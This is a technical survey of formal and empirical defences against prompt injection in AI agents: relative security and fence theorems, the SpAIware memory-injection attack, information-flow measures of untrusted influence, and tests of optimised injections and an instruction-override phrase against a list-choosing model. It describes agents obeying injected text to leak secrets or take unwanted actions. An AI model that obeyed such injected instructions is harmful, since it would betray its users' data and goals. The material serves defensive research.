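Deciding whether an instruction in a recipe is within scope requires judging whether following it serves the user's purpose. Siu and colleagues assign this judgment to one of their oracles. If designers had a reliable version of that oracle, they could run it on every action the agent proposed, and labels would add little protection against hijacking. On this view, defining an endorsement policy for goals is the same problem as alignment.

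The objection is strongest for open-ended delegation, because nobody can state in advance the scope of a request such as "deal with whatever this email needs." It is much weaker for the email sorter, because a programmer can list the three categories and the response to each without a general theory of what users want, and software can check the list. The objection does not apply to plans that need no endorsement.

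Defenders of endorsement can also reply that it makes the exceptions explicit, so reviewers know where to look. Kanniwadi and Myers prove a version of this for programs that pass a set of information-flow checks. Any attack on such a program is equivalent to one by an attacker who can act only at the program's endorsements and declassifications. This limited attacker can supply values for the program to endorse and read the results it declassifies. Reviewers can therefore examine the endorsements and declassifications and ignore the attacker's access to the rest of the program. Kanniwadi and Myers checked the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant, and they cite a 2014 study of app-store verification by Ernst and colleagues as evidence that such reviews work in practice.

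This is a substantial advantage when a program has a few endorsements that stay the same between runs. It is harder to get with agents like Randori, whose model writes new endorsements for every task. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops a careless model from endorsing too freely, and they leave automatic checks of plans before execution to future work. Zhang's system records each decision, but the records grant no authority and mainly help people understand afterwards what happened.

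In the bill-payment task, the plan shows that the payee will come from the file, and an automatic check could flag this before any money moves. But the labels do not record whether the user meant to let the file's author choose the payee, so even a careful reviewer needs to know what the user wanted.

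## A calendar assistant: comparing an agent with one that never obeys injected text

A user lets an agent use their calendar to answer meeting requests sent by email, which can come from anyone, including an attacker. The agent violates noninterference by design, because an attacker who sends the same request in two runs with different calendars gets different replies. A declassification policy could permit this, but someone would have to write one for each task. In PlanTERS, a formal framework for agents, Dongol uses the task as the policy. An agent counts as insecure only if prompt injection lets an attacker learn something that the task would never have disclosed.

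This is also more lenient than calling an agent insecure whenever it obeys a stranger. Suppose that instead of requesting a meeting, the attacker emails the agent an order to send the calendar. If the agent obeys, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

### The reference agent

PlanTERS covers agents that, like CaMeL, fix a plan before they read anything untrusted. Trusted software runs the plan, and a language model does the steps that need one, such as deciding whether an email is a meeting request. A runtime monitor allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted text.

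The attacker writes the untrusted text and also controls how the model reacts to it, including which passages the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them. In the basic version, each instruction the model obeys causes one tool call, which may include anything in the agent's memory. The agent then resumes its plan.

The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. It still reads the text as data, so it answers genuine meeting requests.

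A leak is a pair of possible secrets that the attacker can tell apart. Let Real(s, w) be what the attacker sees when the user's private data is s and the untrusted text is w, and let Ref(s, w) be the same for the reference agent. In simplified form, the agent is relatively secure if, for every pair s and s′,

if Real(s, w) ≠ Real(s′, w) for some w, then Ref(s, v) ≠ Ref(s′, v) for some v.

The text stays the same within each comparison, so any difference in what the attacker sees must come from the private data. But v may differ from w, because the attacker may need a different email to get the same information from the reference agent.

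Now suppose the agent's memory also holds a password reset code from another task. Two injections then give different verdicts:

| Injected instruction | Could another email get this from the reference agent? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "send your calendar" | yes, a genuine meeting request | relatively secure |
| "also include the reset code" | no | leak |

In two runs with the same calendar but different reset codes, the real agent sends different messages, while the reference agent sends the same message in both, whatever email it receives. The favourable result for the calendar applies only to the one injected instruction in the example.

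Relative security limits only the disclosure that injection adds, so someone still has to decide whether the plan itself discloses too much. Dongol proves that checking the reference agent is enough. If the reference agent reveals at most the calendar, so does every relatively secure agent with the same plan and monitor.

### Leaks in processors

The idea comes from research on processors, which save time by predicting which way a branch will go and running ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory whose contents an attacker can infer from timing. Spectre attacks work this way. In the standard example, a program reads item x of an array only if x is within bounds. The attacker supplies valid values until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then supplies one that is out of bounds. The processor reads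 a secret beyond the end of the array before it has finished the check.

Many programs leak information even in ordinary execution. *Triosecuris* (2026), a defence for arbitrary programs, therefore aims only to ensure that running ahead leaks no more than ordinary execution does. *Relative Security* (Dongol, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the leak-by-leak comparison for this setting. An extended version of the same title (Derrick, Dongol and colleagues, 2025) includes an example close to the calendar injection. A program reads item 0 of an array if the attacker's number is below 2. If the attacker supplies 3, running ahead on a wrong guess can expose item 0. The program is still relatively secure, because supplying 1 would expose item 0 in ordinary execution.

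Derrick and colleagues also describe a program that shows why this freedom to choose another input is a weakness. The program reads a secret item only for callers who supply the right password, but a wrong guess by the processor can expose the item without the password. The program still passes, because an attacker could have typed the right password by luck and the definition doesn't consider how hard a leak is to reproduce.

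Dongol gives a version for agents. The plan lets a stranger guess a secret once and replies only "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the agent send the whole secret. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because a stranger can also distinguish any two secrets s and s′ by guessing s to the reference agent, which follows the plan and replies "right" if the secret is s and "wrong" if it is s′. If the secret is a four-digit code, a stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it with the reference agent, while the injected agent sends them the code.

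Dongol's stricter definition, uniform relative security, requires v to depend only on w, so the attacker must choose v without knowing the secrets. A guess chosen this way cannot distinguish two codes if it matches neither, so the agent fails. The calendar assistant still passes, because the same meeting request works for every calendar.

### Early, middle and late fences

Programmers can block Spectre attacks with a fence, an instruction that makes the processor wait until it has determined which branch to take. The counterpart for an agent is a step that withdraws tools. Suppose an agent that can send messages has a plan to read a stranger's email and a secret. The plan also includes a lock, which disables sending for the rest of the run.

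| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected message could contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late | read email, read secret, lock | the secret |
| Middle | read email, lock, read secret | private data already in memory |
| Early | lock, read email, read secret | nothing, because the monitor blocks the message |

On a processor, a fence is best placed as late as is safe, so that the processor can run ahead for longer. Late placement works because the leaking instruction is already at a known place in the program. A prompt injection, however, adds its own leaking call, which the model can make at any point after reading the email.

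### The fence theorem

Dongol's fence theorem states that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

- At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call.
- No later input from the user restores any of those tools.
- Each injected instruction makes a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so the timing cannot depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses.

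The basic theorem covers runs that end. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing, and that denied calls leave no visible trace.

The proof compares the real agent and the reference agent step by step on the same emails. Whenever the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor denies it, nothing else changes, and the reference agent waits. The two agents take all other steps together, so they make the same permitted calls, which is more than relative security requires.

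An agent that handles one request after another eventually needs to regain access to its tools. Dongol proves a version of the theorem for such agents. In this version, the agent regains access only when it starts a fresh session, which erases everything the model retained from untrusted text. The theorem also requires that the model cannot keep obeying injected instructions forever.

SpAIware, a reported attack on ChatGPT, shows how a session can fail to be fresh. A web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. ChatGPT then loaded that instruction into every later conversation and sent the user's messages to the attacker. In Dongol's model of the attack, the fence works again if the monitor treats loading the memory as an untrusted read.

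The single-call condition excludes much of what an injection can do to a language model. In one of Dongol's examples, an injected program makes no calls but replaces the text of a planned message with a secret. The fence doesn't stop this leak, because the plan itself sends the message. Running the injected program in a sandbox that discards its changes to memory does prevent it.

The fence also can't protect the calendar assistant without stopping its work, because the assistant has to send a reply after reading a stranger's email. The user could approve each reply instead. If the user approves only one use of the mail tool, an injected message can use up the approval before the planned reply goes out. Approving the exact text is secure under the theorem's assumptions about what the attacker sees, provided the model eventually stops obeying injected text. An attacker who can also see timing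 may still learn whether a private value equals the approved reply, because the injected copy goes out slightly earlier.

### Twenty-five verdicts

Dongol applied the definition to 25 small agents. Ten are secure and nine leak. The verdicts on the other six depend on what the attacker can see or on assumptions about the model and the injection. A proof that an agent leaks also provides a test, made up of two secrets, one attacker input and an observation that differs between the secrets.

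Six of the ten favourable verdicts cover only the injections in the example. For instance, one agent is allowed to fetch only a particular newsletter from the web. It is secure against an order to send a secret to the attacker's site and against an order to fetch the newsletter. But a different injection could tell it to fetch the newsletter if the secret is 0 and the attacker's site otherwise. The monitor would block only the fetch from the attacker's site, so anyone who can see whether a fetch happened would learn whether the secret is 0.

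Another case tests spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it. Because the attacker controls the model's reactions, the model can treat marked text exactly as it would treat the same text unmarked. The agent therefore leaks under any marking scheme that preserves the text, unless one assumes the model respects the marks. The proof cannot establish that assumption, though benchmarks can provide evidence for it.

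The theory and all the cases are formalised in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped write the theorems and proofs, and Isabelle checked every proof.

### From leaks to goals

Relative security covers only leaks. If an injected email makes the calendar assistant delete every appointment and the attacker sees nothing, the assistant has leaked nothing. Dongol places such hijacking outside the scope of PlanTERS. The framework also excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, like the inbox agent that forwarded its user's messages. Such an agent has no plan before it reads untrusted text, so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

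Even within this scope, a relatively secure agent may have an unstable goal. When the calendar assistant obeys the order to send the calendar, it is working for the stranger. In the terms of the kettle example, its decision rule has changed, even though the attacker gained nothing from the change.

When injected text causes a payment, nobody rolls it back the way a processor rolls back a wrong guess. Dongol therefore uses relative integrity, the criterion from the invoice example, to compare actions as well. This criterion also lets the reference agent read different text. Robustness is a stronger requirement under which the reference agent must also reproduce each leak together with the trusted inputs and effects of the runs in which the leak occurred. The guessing agent should fail robustness because its reference agent never sends the whole secret.

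A condition closer to goal stability would make both agents read the same text. This is an extrapolation from the published definitions for agents:

Act_real(r, w) = Act_ref(r, w) for every request r and every untrusted text w,

where each side is the list of tool calls that the monitor permits. There is a precedent in the Spectre literature, where some earlier definitions compare the two executions on the same input. Derrick and colleagues point out that such definitions reject the password program.

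Suppose the kettle agent has a fixed plan to compare prices and buy the cheapest kettle under $40. The two conditions would then give these results:

| Untrusted text | Relative integrity | Same-text condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An honest price change | pass | pass |
| A false price | pass | pass |
| An instruction to buy a gift card | fail | fail |
| An instruction to buy the dearer kettle | pass | fail |

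When the calendar assistant obeys the order to send the calendar, its results match the last row. It passes relative integrity because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same message, but it fails the same-text condition because the reference agent ignores the order.

The same-text condition separates evidence from instructions, as the decision-rule condition was meant to. The proof of the fence theorem already shows that agents meeting the theorem's conditions satisfy the same-text condition, because the real and reference agents make the same permitted calls on the same emails. As in Fides, this protects the action sequence, but the model may still adopt the attacker's aim.

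Outside a mathematical model, the reference agent is hard to obtain. PlanTERS represents the model's honest work as a fixed function, but nobody has a language model that reads everything and never obeys any of it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) approximates one while the agent runs. Before each tool call, it reruns the agent on a version of the untrusted text rewritten to weaken any instructions, and blocks the call if the rerun does not produce a similar one. The rerun keeps the earlier steps unchanged so that differences do not build up.

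In tests with four models and two benchmarks, no fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard. Performance without attacks fell by about 3%, and the agents used about twice as many tokens. Attacks optimised against the defence succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5, compared with at least 29.5% for other defences that had done well against fixed attacks. He and colleagues state that AttriGuard is not provably robust. Its advantage for protecting goals is that it works on agents without a fixed plan and covers harmful actions that leak no information.

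The definition from Siu and colleagues also covers such agents, but it relies on an ideal function that identifies which inputs acted as instructions for each action. The same-text condition instead needs a reference agent, which may be just as hard to build.

### A useless agent passes

If the monitor denies every call, the real agent and the reference agent both do nothing, so the real agent is relatively secure. It also satisfies relative integrity and the same-text condition. Dongol notes that designers must check separately whether the agent completes its tasks.

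Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, describe the same problem for security monitors in general. A monitor that outputs nothing can enforce any property they consider, "but often not in a useful manner". They therefore also require transparency, which means that a monitor must preserve the meaning of runs that already obey the property.

Giving both agents the same monitor can also make a stricter monitor look worse. Suppose the plan sends a report to a stranger by design, and an injection makes the agent fetch a web address that contains the same report. The agent is relatively secure, because the reference agent discloses the report too. If a stricter monitor disables sending but still allows the fetch, the reference agent discloses nothing, so the fetch counts as a leak.

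Removing the monitor from only the reference agent would extend the same-text condition to include transparency. The real agent, with its monitor, would then have to act as the reference agent does without one. A monitor that denies everything would fail as soon as the plan called for a reply. A fence on sending would fail for the calendar assistant but pass for an agent that only shows its user a summary. However, a monitor could no longer correct a bad plan, because blocking any planned call would count as a violation.

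An agent with a bad plan passes even this version. If the planner ignores the request and always buys a gift card, the reference agent buys one too. Dongol does not count an attack that works equally well against the reference agent, reasoning that the flaw is in the reference and designers should fix it there, for example by changing the plan. The CaMeL plan that followed whatever instructions were in a bank customer's file has such a flaw, because its reference agent would follow them too.

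## A hiring agent: measuring untrusted influence in bits

In an example from *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), a company has an agent screen job applications and tells it to advance only candidates with at least five years of professional Python and machine-learning experience. One applicant's CV shows two years of JavaScript and some Python, and also contains an instruction to recommend the applicant anyway, at a salary of $200,000. The agent obeys this instruction. *GIF* estimates that the injected instruction contributed 82 bits to the recommendation, the company's own instructions 27 bits and the rest of the text 16 bits.

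Noninterference gives only a pass or a fail, and it fails any agent that uses what it reads in the CV. Quantitative information flow measures, in bits, how much one part of a system's input affects its output. It suggests a looser standard, under which the CV may have only a little influence. Whether that standard can protect an agent's goal depends on what the bits measure.

### Measuring a leak

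Researchers first developed these measures for secrets. If a secret X has the value x with probability p(x), its Shannon entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

This is the uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit, and a random 32-bit number has 32. The leak is the drop in uncertainty when an attacker sees the program's output Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, and I(X; Y) is the mutual information. A program that prints the last 5 bits of a random 32-bit number leaks 5 bits and leaves 27 unknown.

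Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), showed that this measure can put programs in the wrong order when the danger is that someone guesses the secret in one try. Take a random 64-bit secret and three programs:

- A prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1.
- B prints the last 9 bits.
- C prints everything except the last 3 bits.

| Program | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the secret afterwards |
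| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8.2 bits | about 61 bits | about 1 in 8 |
| B | 9 bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
| C | 61 bits | 61 bits | 1 in 8 |

B is slightly worse than A by Shannon's measure, even though A reveals the whole secret one time in eight and B leaves it almost impossible to guess.

Smith's alternative starts from the attacker's chance of success. The vulnerability V(X) is the probability of the most likely value, which is the best anyone can do with one guess. V(X | Y) is the average chance after seeing the output. Min-entropy leakage is then

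log₂ [V(X | Y) / V(X)],

so each leaked bit doubles the attacker's chance. Program A raises it from 1 in 2⁶⁴ to about 1 in 2³, which is 61 doublings.

A third measure, channel capacity, is the largest mutual information that any distribution of the input could produce. It suits cases where the distribution is unknown. Smith proved that for a deterministic program with n possible outputs and a uniformly random secret, min-entropy leakage and capacity are both log₂ n. The result does not extend to programs that use randomness, and Smith suspected the match was a coincidence. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* calls the relative merits of Shannon entropy and min-entropy a "long standing debate".

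### From leakage to influence

Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity* (2010), adapted Shannon leakage to integrity. Let U be the untrusted input, T the trusted input and O the trusted output. They define contamination as

I(U; O | T),

which is the formula for leakage with "secret" replaced by "untrusted" and "public" by "trusted".

The formula holds the trusted input fixed because it could otherwise miss the untrusted input's influence. Suppose a program takes one untrusted bit and one trusted bit, and outputs 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If the trusted bit is random and we ignore its value, the mutual information between the untrusted bit and the output is 0. With the trusted bit fixed, flipping the untrusted bit always flips the output, so the contamination is 1 bit. For a hiring agent, holding the trusted input fixed means comparing different CVs under the same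 request.

Contamination is an average, which is a weakness when an attacker chooses the input. Suppose every applicant pastes in the same instruction telling the agent to recommend them, and it always does. The output never varies, so the contamination is 0, even though the instruction decides every case.

Channel capacity avoids this problem because it covers every distribution the attacker might choose. James Newsome, Stephen McCamant and Dawn Song had already applied this kind of measure to integrity in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (2009), and called the result quantitative influence.

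Clarkson and Schneider's other measure, suppression, compares a program with its specification. If S is the correct output and O is the actual one, suppression is H(S | O), the information about the correct output that the actual output does not convey. Suppose a company holds verified employment records that determine who qualifies, and half the candidates do.

| Agent | Contamination | Suppression |
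| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends everyone, whatever it reads | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Obeys the same instruction in every CV | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Recommends exactly the unqualified candidates | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Suppression detects the first agent, which passes noninterference as the faulty shopping agent did. The third agent gets a perfect score because anyone who knows its answers are reversed can recover the correct ones. Clarkson and Schneider intend this, since they want to know whether information survives, but the score is badly wrong as a measure of whether an agent pursues its objective.

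The specification in their model also receives no untrusted input. In the original hiring example, the CV is the only source of information about the candidate's experience, so the correct answer depends on untrusted input.

Contamination has an exact counterpart for secrets, but Clarkson and Schneider found no useful counterpart for suppression. They conclude that Biba's parallel between integrity and secrecy is incomplete. The *Preface to the special issue on quantitative information flow* says that quantifying integrity has also received "much less attention" than quantifying confidentiality. Chothia, Novakovic and Singh later built a tool that calculates Clarkson and Schneider's measures, but only for programs in a small imperative language, which are very different from a language model.

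### At most log₂ n bits

Capacity gives a simple limit on influence. Fix the user's request, and suppose a deterministic agent can be pushed to n different outputs by changing the untrusted text W. The text determines the output O, so H(O | W) = 0, and

I(W; O) = H(O) − H(O | W) = H(O).

The entropy of n outcomes is at most log₂ n:

Σ p(o) log₂ (1/p(o)) ≤ log₂ Σ p(o) · (1/p(o)) = log₂ n

The inequality holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The two sides are equal when all n outputs are equally likely, and an attacker can arrange that by choosing among n suitable texts. The agent's capacity is therefore log₂ n. If n = 1, the capacity is 0 bits and the agent satisfies noninterference for that request.

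Min-entropy leakage has the same upper bound. For each output, the probability that it occurs and the attacker then guesses the input correctly is at most V(W). The sum over n outputs is at most n · V(W), so seeing the output multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most n.

If an agent's model answers with some randomness, H(O | W) may be greater than 0, which can only reduce the influence. The ceiling still holds but may be far too high. For example, an agent that ignores the CV and flips a coin has two possible outputs, but the CV has no influence on which one it gives.

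In practice, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability at every step, so if the model writes freely, n counts every text it could write. The bound is useful only when ordinary software restricts the output, as when the email sorter endorses one word from a short list. A run that never finishes also counts as an output if anyone can notice it.

### When one bit is worse than three

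Suppose an agent files emails under one of ten tags. A stranger who writes an email can have up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of influence over the tag. At worst, a message may sit in the wrong folder for a day. Now suppose another agent reads an invoice and either pays it or refuses. The sender has at most 1 bit of influence, but that bit could cost the company $50,000. A 2-bit cap on untrusted influence would rule out letting the stranger's email determine the tag, but would allow the invoice to determine whether the company pays.

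The kettle example shows the same problem for goals. The agent buys kettle A, kettle B or a gift card depending on which of the four pages it reads, so the pages have log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence. If the agent believed the prices but ignored the injected instruction, it would buy only A or B, and the pages would have 1 bit of influence. The hijacking therefore adds about 0.6 bits, less than the 1 bit from the ordinary choice between the two kettles.

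One can remove the legitimate influence by holding the agent's permitted beliefs fixed as well as the request. Smith listed explicitly allowed flows as a topic for future work and suggested handling them by conditioning. Applied to the decision-rule condition, this would give the following measure, which is an extrapolation and not a published definition:

excess(r) = the maximum over b of log₂ |{Act(r, w) : Bel(w) = b}|

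The excess measures, in bits, how many different actions the agent can take across pages that give it the same beliefs b, using the b that allows the most actions. With the prices on page 1, the original agent can buy kettle A or a gift card, so its excess is at least 1 bit. The agent that ignores instructions has an excess of 0. An agent's excess is 0 exactly when it passes the outside tester's version of the decision-rule condition.

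This improves on counting all influence, but choosing Bel is still difficult, and the size of a positive result is still a poor guide to harm. One unauthorised bit is enough to replace the user's objective with a stranger's. An agent may also let a page's instructions choose among 16 colours of wrapping paper, which is 4 bits, without harming the user.

Small influences also accumulate. If strangers can affect k of an agent's choices, each with n options, there are up to nᵏ possible action sequences, so their influence is at most k log₂ n bits. Twenty decisions to pay or refuse allow up to 20 bits of influence, or about a million possible sequences.

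Several tests together can leak far fewer bits than the sum of what each leaks alone. Smith compares two ways of finding a secret number. A password checker tests whether a guess equals the secret, while a binary search tests whether the secret is larger than the guess. Each test leaks 1 bit by Smith's measure. After k tests, the password checker can distinguish at most k + 1 cases and the binary search up to 2ᵏ, so 20 tests leak at most about 4.4 bits with the password checker and up to 20 bits with the binary search.

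Agents can have either pattern. An agent that reads up to 20 pages and stops at the first one that reports an item in stock has only 21 possible outcomes, while an agent that takes a separate action for each page has 2²⁰. A rule that limits each page to 1 bit treats both agents the same. The retry loop that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL works like the binary search.

Clarkson and Schneider also calculate the total contamination when the untrusted input stays the same across several runs. After each run, they update the probabilities of the possible inputs based on the output, then use them to calculate the next run's contamination. If one run copies the last bit of the input to the output and the next copies the last two, the total is 2 bits, not 3, because the second run repeats a bit that the first had already copied.

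### Weighting outcomes by their stakes

The three programs in Smith's comparison show that no single number measures every threat. Programs A and C have almost the same min-entropy leakage. If the attacker gets several guesses, C is worse, because it always narrows the secret to 8 values. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, A may be worse, because the attacker can wait to guess until A prints the whole secret.

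Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the analyst state what the attacker wants. A gain function g(a, x) gives the benefit of making guess a when the secret is x. The attacker's best expected gain before seeing any output is

V_g(X) = max over a of Σ p(x) g(a, x).

The g-leakage is log₂ of the factor by which the output raises this gain. If g is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for any other, this is Smith's min-entropy leakage. Other choices of g reward a guess close to the secret, a guess at part of it or one of its properties, or a correct guess within several tries.

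These functions weight guesses about secrets. For influence, the corresponding weights would go on what the agent does. Let loss(r, s, a) be the cost to the user when the request is r, the true state of the world is s, and the agent takes action a. The damage that untrusted text can do is then

damage(r, s) = max over w of loss(r, s, Act(r, w)) − loss(r, s, Act(r, w₀)),

where w₀ is what an honest source would have written. This is again an extrapolation. If a wrong tag costs $1 and paying a forged invoice costs $50,000, the measure puts the two agents in the right order.

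It requires a lot of information, however. Someone has to assign a loss to every action under every request, which amounts to writing down the user's objective as numbers. A payment has a dollar amount, but no such figure comes with recommending an unqualified engineer or forwarding a private message. The loss also depends on the true state of the world. Paying an invoice is correct only if the invoice is genuine, and the agent's evidence about that may come from a forger.

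A designer who had the complete loss function could use it to check each proposed action directly. The same objection applies to endorsement policies. Partial knowledge can still be useful. A payment tool that refuses amounts above $100 and accepts at most three payments a day limits the damage, though it doesn't protect the objective. Strangers can cost the user at most $300 a day through that tool, whatever they write and however many bits of influence they have.

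### Measuring influence inside a language model

Counting outputs requires knowing which outputs an attacker can reach, and nobody can test every possible CV. Geometric Information Flow (GIF), the method used to calculate the figures in the hiring example, instead measures how sensitive the model is to small changes in the text it was given.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF measures a passage's influence by hypothetically adding small random noise U, with variance τ, to the passage's embeddings while keeping everything else the same. The influence is the mutual information I(U; Y) between the noise and the next token Y. If the noise barely changes the probabilities of the next token, the passage has little influence on that token.

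Calculating this exactly would mean averaging the model's output over all possible noise, so Štorek and colleagues use an approximation:

1. Measure how the model's internal state responds to small changes in the passage. To first order this is a matrix, called the Jacobian.
2. Combine the Jacobian with the sensitivity of the next-token probabilities to get a second matrix, M. For a small change u, the probabilities move by about ½ uᵀMu, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
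3. Replace the model with a simple linear channel that has Gaussian noise and the same sensitivities. Its mutual information has an exact formula.

If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of M, which give the sensitivity in independent directions, the formula is

GIF = ½ Σ log (1 + τλᵢ).

The main theorem is that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ approaches 0,

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. For very small noise, then, the approximation does not understate the true influence. Štorek and colleagues checked the mathematics in Lean. The proof assumes that the model's internal state changes smoothly near the given text. The working system also uses a faster, randomised estimate of the sum of the eigenvalues, and the Lean proof takes the known accuracy guarantee for that estimate as an assumption. Štorek and colleagues note that none of this verifies a deployed model.

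### Why small changes do not bound large ones

Štorek and colleagues state that their analysis does not cover arbitrary changes to the prompt, which an attacker is free to make. Their theorem concerns noise that shrinks towards zero, but replacing even one word makes the embedding jump.

A model with one input number illustrates the difference. Suppose a CV consists of a single number x, and the agent recommends the candidate with probability

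p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 1))).

At x = 0 the probability of a recommendation is about 2 in a billion, and at x = 2 a recommendation is almost certain. With τ = 0.01, the formula gives about 6 billionths of a bit at x = 0. Yet an applicant who can choose between 0 and 2 controls almost the whole decision, which is 1 bit.

The formula gives the same tiny value at x = 2, because once the model is nearly certain, small changes barely affect its output. A low score therefore does not show that a passage had no effect, even on the output the model just produced. An injected instruction that the model obeys with complete confidence could in principle score close to zero.

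The scores are also not bits in the sense of the log₂ n bound. They depend on the chosen τ, and the substitute channel has a continuous output, so no count of outcomes limits its capacity. A decision that only recommends or rejects could carry at most 1 bit from the CV. The 82 bits in the hiring example are better compared with the 27 and the 16 than read as an amount of control.

In the main tests, Štorek and colleagues used the scores to rank the tokens an agent had read by their influence on each of its actions, then checked how many of the top tokens belonged to an injected instruction or to private data. They used recorded runs from six open-weight models on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB test attacks on agents with tools, and AgentDAM tests whether web agents disclose private information. The table shows how well the top 50 tokens separated runs with violations from runs without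 them, on the scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

| Benchmark | GIF | Simpler gradient method | Attention-based method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| MSB | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The attention-based method identifies the earlier tokens the model attends to most. The simpler gradient method measures each token's effect on the score of the token the model produced and ignores the rest of the distribution. It does nearly as well as GIF here, so the results are stronger evidence for measuring sensitivity in general than for GIF's particular formula.

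In these tests the evaluators already knew which tokens were injected or private, but a deployed system would not. High influence from an untrusted passage may also be legitimate, as when a candidate's experience decides the recommendation. Štorek and colleagues therefore pass the most influential untrusted passages to a second language model, which allows or denies the action. Given these passages, the second model did between 0.97 and 1.22 times as well as it did when reading the whole record. On AgentDojo and MSB, showing it only the single most influential passage cut the number of tokens by 63% to 73%. With three passages, the small model Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 on those two benchmarks at less than an eightieth of the cost.

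The influence scores can also come from a different model than the one that produces the output. Replacing GPT OSS 120B with a model 200 times smaller changed a combined measure of the judge's accuracy by at most 0.7 points. The method can therefore be used with models whose internals are private. However, the theorem concerns the model that produces the output, so scores from a different model match it even less closely.

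In one run, an injected instruction told the agent to send the contents of a particular email to an outside address. The agent wrote to that address but sent details of a calendar event instead, so the benchmark counted the attack as failed. GIF attributed 31% of the influence on the recipient's address to the injected text. Measuring influence can therefore reveal a partial hijacking that would be missed by checking only whether the attacker achieved the final aim. Deciding whether the influence was acceptable still depends on the second model's understanding of what the user wanted.

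### 510 decisions from a short list

A more direct way to limit influence is to let the model choose only from a list. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested this with TypeSafe AI's model Jev, which outputs only one option from a list supplied by the developer and a probability for each option.

InjecAgent is a prompt injection benchmark with 1,054 cases. Wu and Lim used the 510 in which the attacker tries to cause direct harm, which pair each of 30 attacker goals with each of 17 ordinary tasks. They recreated the moment just after the agent has read the attacker's text. In the main tests, Jev could finish the user's task, use the user's tool again, or use the tool the attacker wanted. Because there were three options, the attacker could have at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence in each case.

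| Attack | Average change in the probability of the attacker's option | Cases in which the attack succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | +0.043 | 9 of 510 (1.8%) |
| Original text with a phrase to override earlier instructions | +0.009 | 0 of 510 |

The override phrase had made the same attacks stronger against some text-writing agents, but here it made them weaker. Giving Jev eight options did not change the order of the two attacks.

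Wu and Lim then gave an automated attacker access to Jev's probabilities and let it try 24 variations of each text. The average of the best probabilities it found rose from 0.043 to 0.084. They retested each final text with five new calls and counted a success if Jev chose the attacker's option in at least three. Successes rose from 9 cases to 18, or 3.5% of all cases. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0% to 10%, because the successes came from only a few kinds of case.

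Those 18 successes were spread very unevenly across the cases. The next table groups the cases by the safe option's lead over the attacker's option under the original attack, and by how much of the tool's result the attacker had written.

| Lead of the safe option | Attacker's text | Successes after 24 variations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 0.1 | part of a longer result | 12 of 12 |
| At most 0.1 | most of the result | 1 of 1 |
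| More than 0.1 | part of a longer result | 1 of 468 |
| More than 0.1 | most of the result | 4 of 29 |

All 510 cases have the same ceiling of 1.6 bits, but the attacker almost always fails in one group and always succeeds in another. The ceiling doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the length of the list, and the attacker's chances also depend on how close the decision was. Wu and Lim treat the grouping as exploratory. All 13 successes in which the attacker wrote only part of the result involved the same goal, an emergency dispatch.

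Suppose an attacker is equally likely to attack or not, and an attack raises the probability of a harmful option from 0 to 0.043. The mutual information between the attacker's decision and whether the agent takes that option is about 0.02 bits. A company might accept that figure for its typical application, but the same attacker may have almost complete control when the decision is already close, and an average can hide those cases.

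The tests measure which tool Jev selects, not whether the resulting action would succeed, and they cover one version of one model. Wu and Lim do not compare Jev's overall security with that of text-writing models. They do separate changes in probability from changes in the selected action, which matters for goal stability. In most cases the injected text left the action unchanged, so a test of the action sequence would detect no interference. But the probabilities often changed anyway, and the automated attacker could use those changes to improve its attacks.

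## A paper reviewer: influence that contains no instruction

An editor asks an agent to score a submitted paper from 1 to 10. The paper describes itself as "widely regarded by leading experts as the best work in this field", and the agent gives it a higher score than it would have given without that sentence. Qu and colleagues use a case like this to show what defences against prompt injection miss. The paper contains no command, so a filter for injected instructions has nothing to remove. The agent also has to read the text to judge the paper.

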